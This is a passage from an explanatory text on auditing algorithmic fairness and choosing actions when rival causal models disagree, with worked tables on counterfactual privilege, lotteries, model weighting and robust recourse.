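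The audit is also sensitive to wrong constraints. In a simulation with two features, the positive switch rate of the gradient boosting program averaged 21% without constraints (range 0 to 68%). Ruling out causes of A raised the average to 60% (range 50 to 71%), while forbidding the arrow from A to the first feature instead lowered it to 0.3% (range 0 to 5%). An auditor who forbade that arrow by mistake would have confidently concluded that the program was fair.

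Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree, on a scale from 0 (each arrow is always present or always absent) to 1 (each is present half the time). On the Adult data, constraints raised this figure from 0.50 to 0.67 but also made the verdict of unfairness to women clearer. An auditor should therefore look at the range of the switch rates instead of the disagreement between graphs. The Adult result is less secure than the others because it rests on only ten samples, and the paper reports 29 different partial graphs from them, although ten samples can yield at most ten.

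### Choosing an action when the models disagree

The fair subset can also contain different actions under rival models. Suppose a decision-maker has four allowed actions and a tolerance of τ = 5. The table gives invented values for the largest counterfactual privilege of anyone affected, meaning how much better off that person is than they would have been with another value of A.

| Action | Benefit | Privilege, model 1 | Privilege, model 2 | Fair under |
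|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 | 8 | Model 1 only |
| Q | 8 | 9 | 1 | Model 2 only |
| R | 5 | 2 | 4 | Both |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |

A decision-maker who trusts model 1 picks P, and one who trusts model 2 picks Q. If the decision must be fair under both models, the only options are R and doing nothing, so the benefit falls to 5.

A lottery can recover much of the loss if the decision-maker is allowed to measure expected privilege before the draw. Choosing P with a probability of 55%, Q with 35% and nothing with 10% gives an expected benefit of 8.3. The expected privilege is at most 4.8 under model 1 and 4.75 under model 2. But there is a 90% chance that the draw selects an action that exceeds the tolerance under one of the models. The lottery therefore makes more sense for a decision that recurs every year than for one whose effects last for decades.

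### Insisting on every model or weighting them

The decision-maker could instead weight the models by plausibility. If model 1 has probability w, the average privilege of P is 3w + 8(1 − w), which is below 5 when w is above 0.6. The average for Q is 9w + (1 − w), which is below 5 when w is below 0.5. For values of w from 0.5 to 0.6, R is still the best choice.

Averages can hide serious unfairness. At w = 0.4, Q passes with an average of 4.2, despite a 40% chance that somebody has a privilege of 9. Russell and colleagues similarly reject averaging fair predictors across models, because the result may be clearly unfair under one or even all of the models. They add that a regulator may want to limit the worst case.

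A stricter way to use weights is to limit the total weight of the models under which an action may fail. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, study this rule for *recourse*, which means advising rejected applicants what to change in order to be accepted. Their test is whether the advice works, not whether it is fair, but they face the same choice between insisting on every graph and accepting most of them. In simulations with 20 variables and 20 equally weighted graphs, they compared the two rules on 1,000 applicants:

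| Advice must work under | Applicants who got advice | Applicants for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Every graph | 341 | 251 |
| Graphs with 80% of the weight | 436 | 184 |

The looser rule gave more people advice but helped fewer of them. It allows an action to fail under any four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of them. A search for the easiest action will tend to pick one that fails under some of the graphs, because the rule permits it.

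In a simulated loan application where applicants could not change their savings directly, the rule requiring success under all eight candidate graphs gave advice to only 19 of 1,000 applicants. The looser rule, which required success under half of the graphs, gave advice to 202 and helped more people in total.

To set the weights, *CausalGuard* (2026) starts with prior probabilities for individual arrows, samples graphs from them and scores each one. Data can lower the weight of a graph that fits badly, but the three graphs represented by A – B – C fit the data equally well, so only prior knowledge can distinguish them.

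Insisting that the requirement hold under every model seems right when the list is short, each model has a serious defender and the harm would be hard to undo. It works badly when an algorithm has produced hundreds of graphs, because one implausible graph can rule out every useful action. In that case the decision-maker can combine the two approaches, for example by requiring a privilege below 5 under models that together have 90% of the weight and below 8 under all models.

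### If no action passes under every model

If R were unavailable and a third model implied that people had a privilege of 6 without any action, nothing in the table would pass. Zennaro and Ivanovska leave the corresponding problem for merged graphs to future work, but several remedies are available.

The decision-maker can first identify which disagreement blocks which action. In the original table, P fails only under model 2 and Q only under model 1. Li and colleagues likewise recommend stating, with any advice, the graphs under which it fails. If the two models are equally likely, finding out which is right raises the expected benefit from 5 to 9, so a study that settles the question is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. The study may have to be an experiment if both models fit the existing records equally well.

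A combination of actions may also satisfy the requirement when each action alone does not. In an example from Li and colleagues, nobody knows whether a mortgage applicant's saving reduces debt or the debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each causal model fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works under both models but takes somewhat more effort.

If neither remedy works, the decision-maker can raise τ just enough to admit one action. With only P and Q available, that action is P, whose worst-case privilege is 8, compared with 9 for Q. Raising the tolerance openly is better than quietly dropping the model that blocks the action. In their argument about demographic parity, Rosenblatt and Witter showed how much an organisation can get away with if it may choose its causal model after seeing the result. The decision-maker should therefore record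 the reasons for excluding a model before anybody calculates which actions that model would block.
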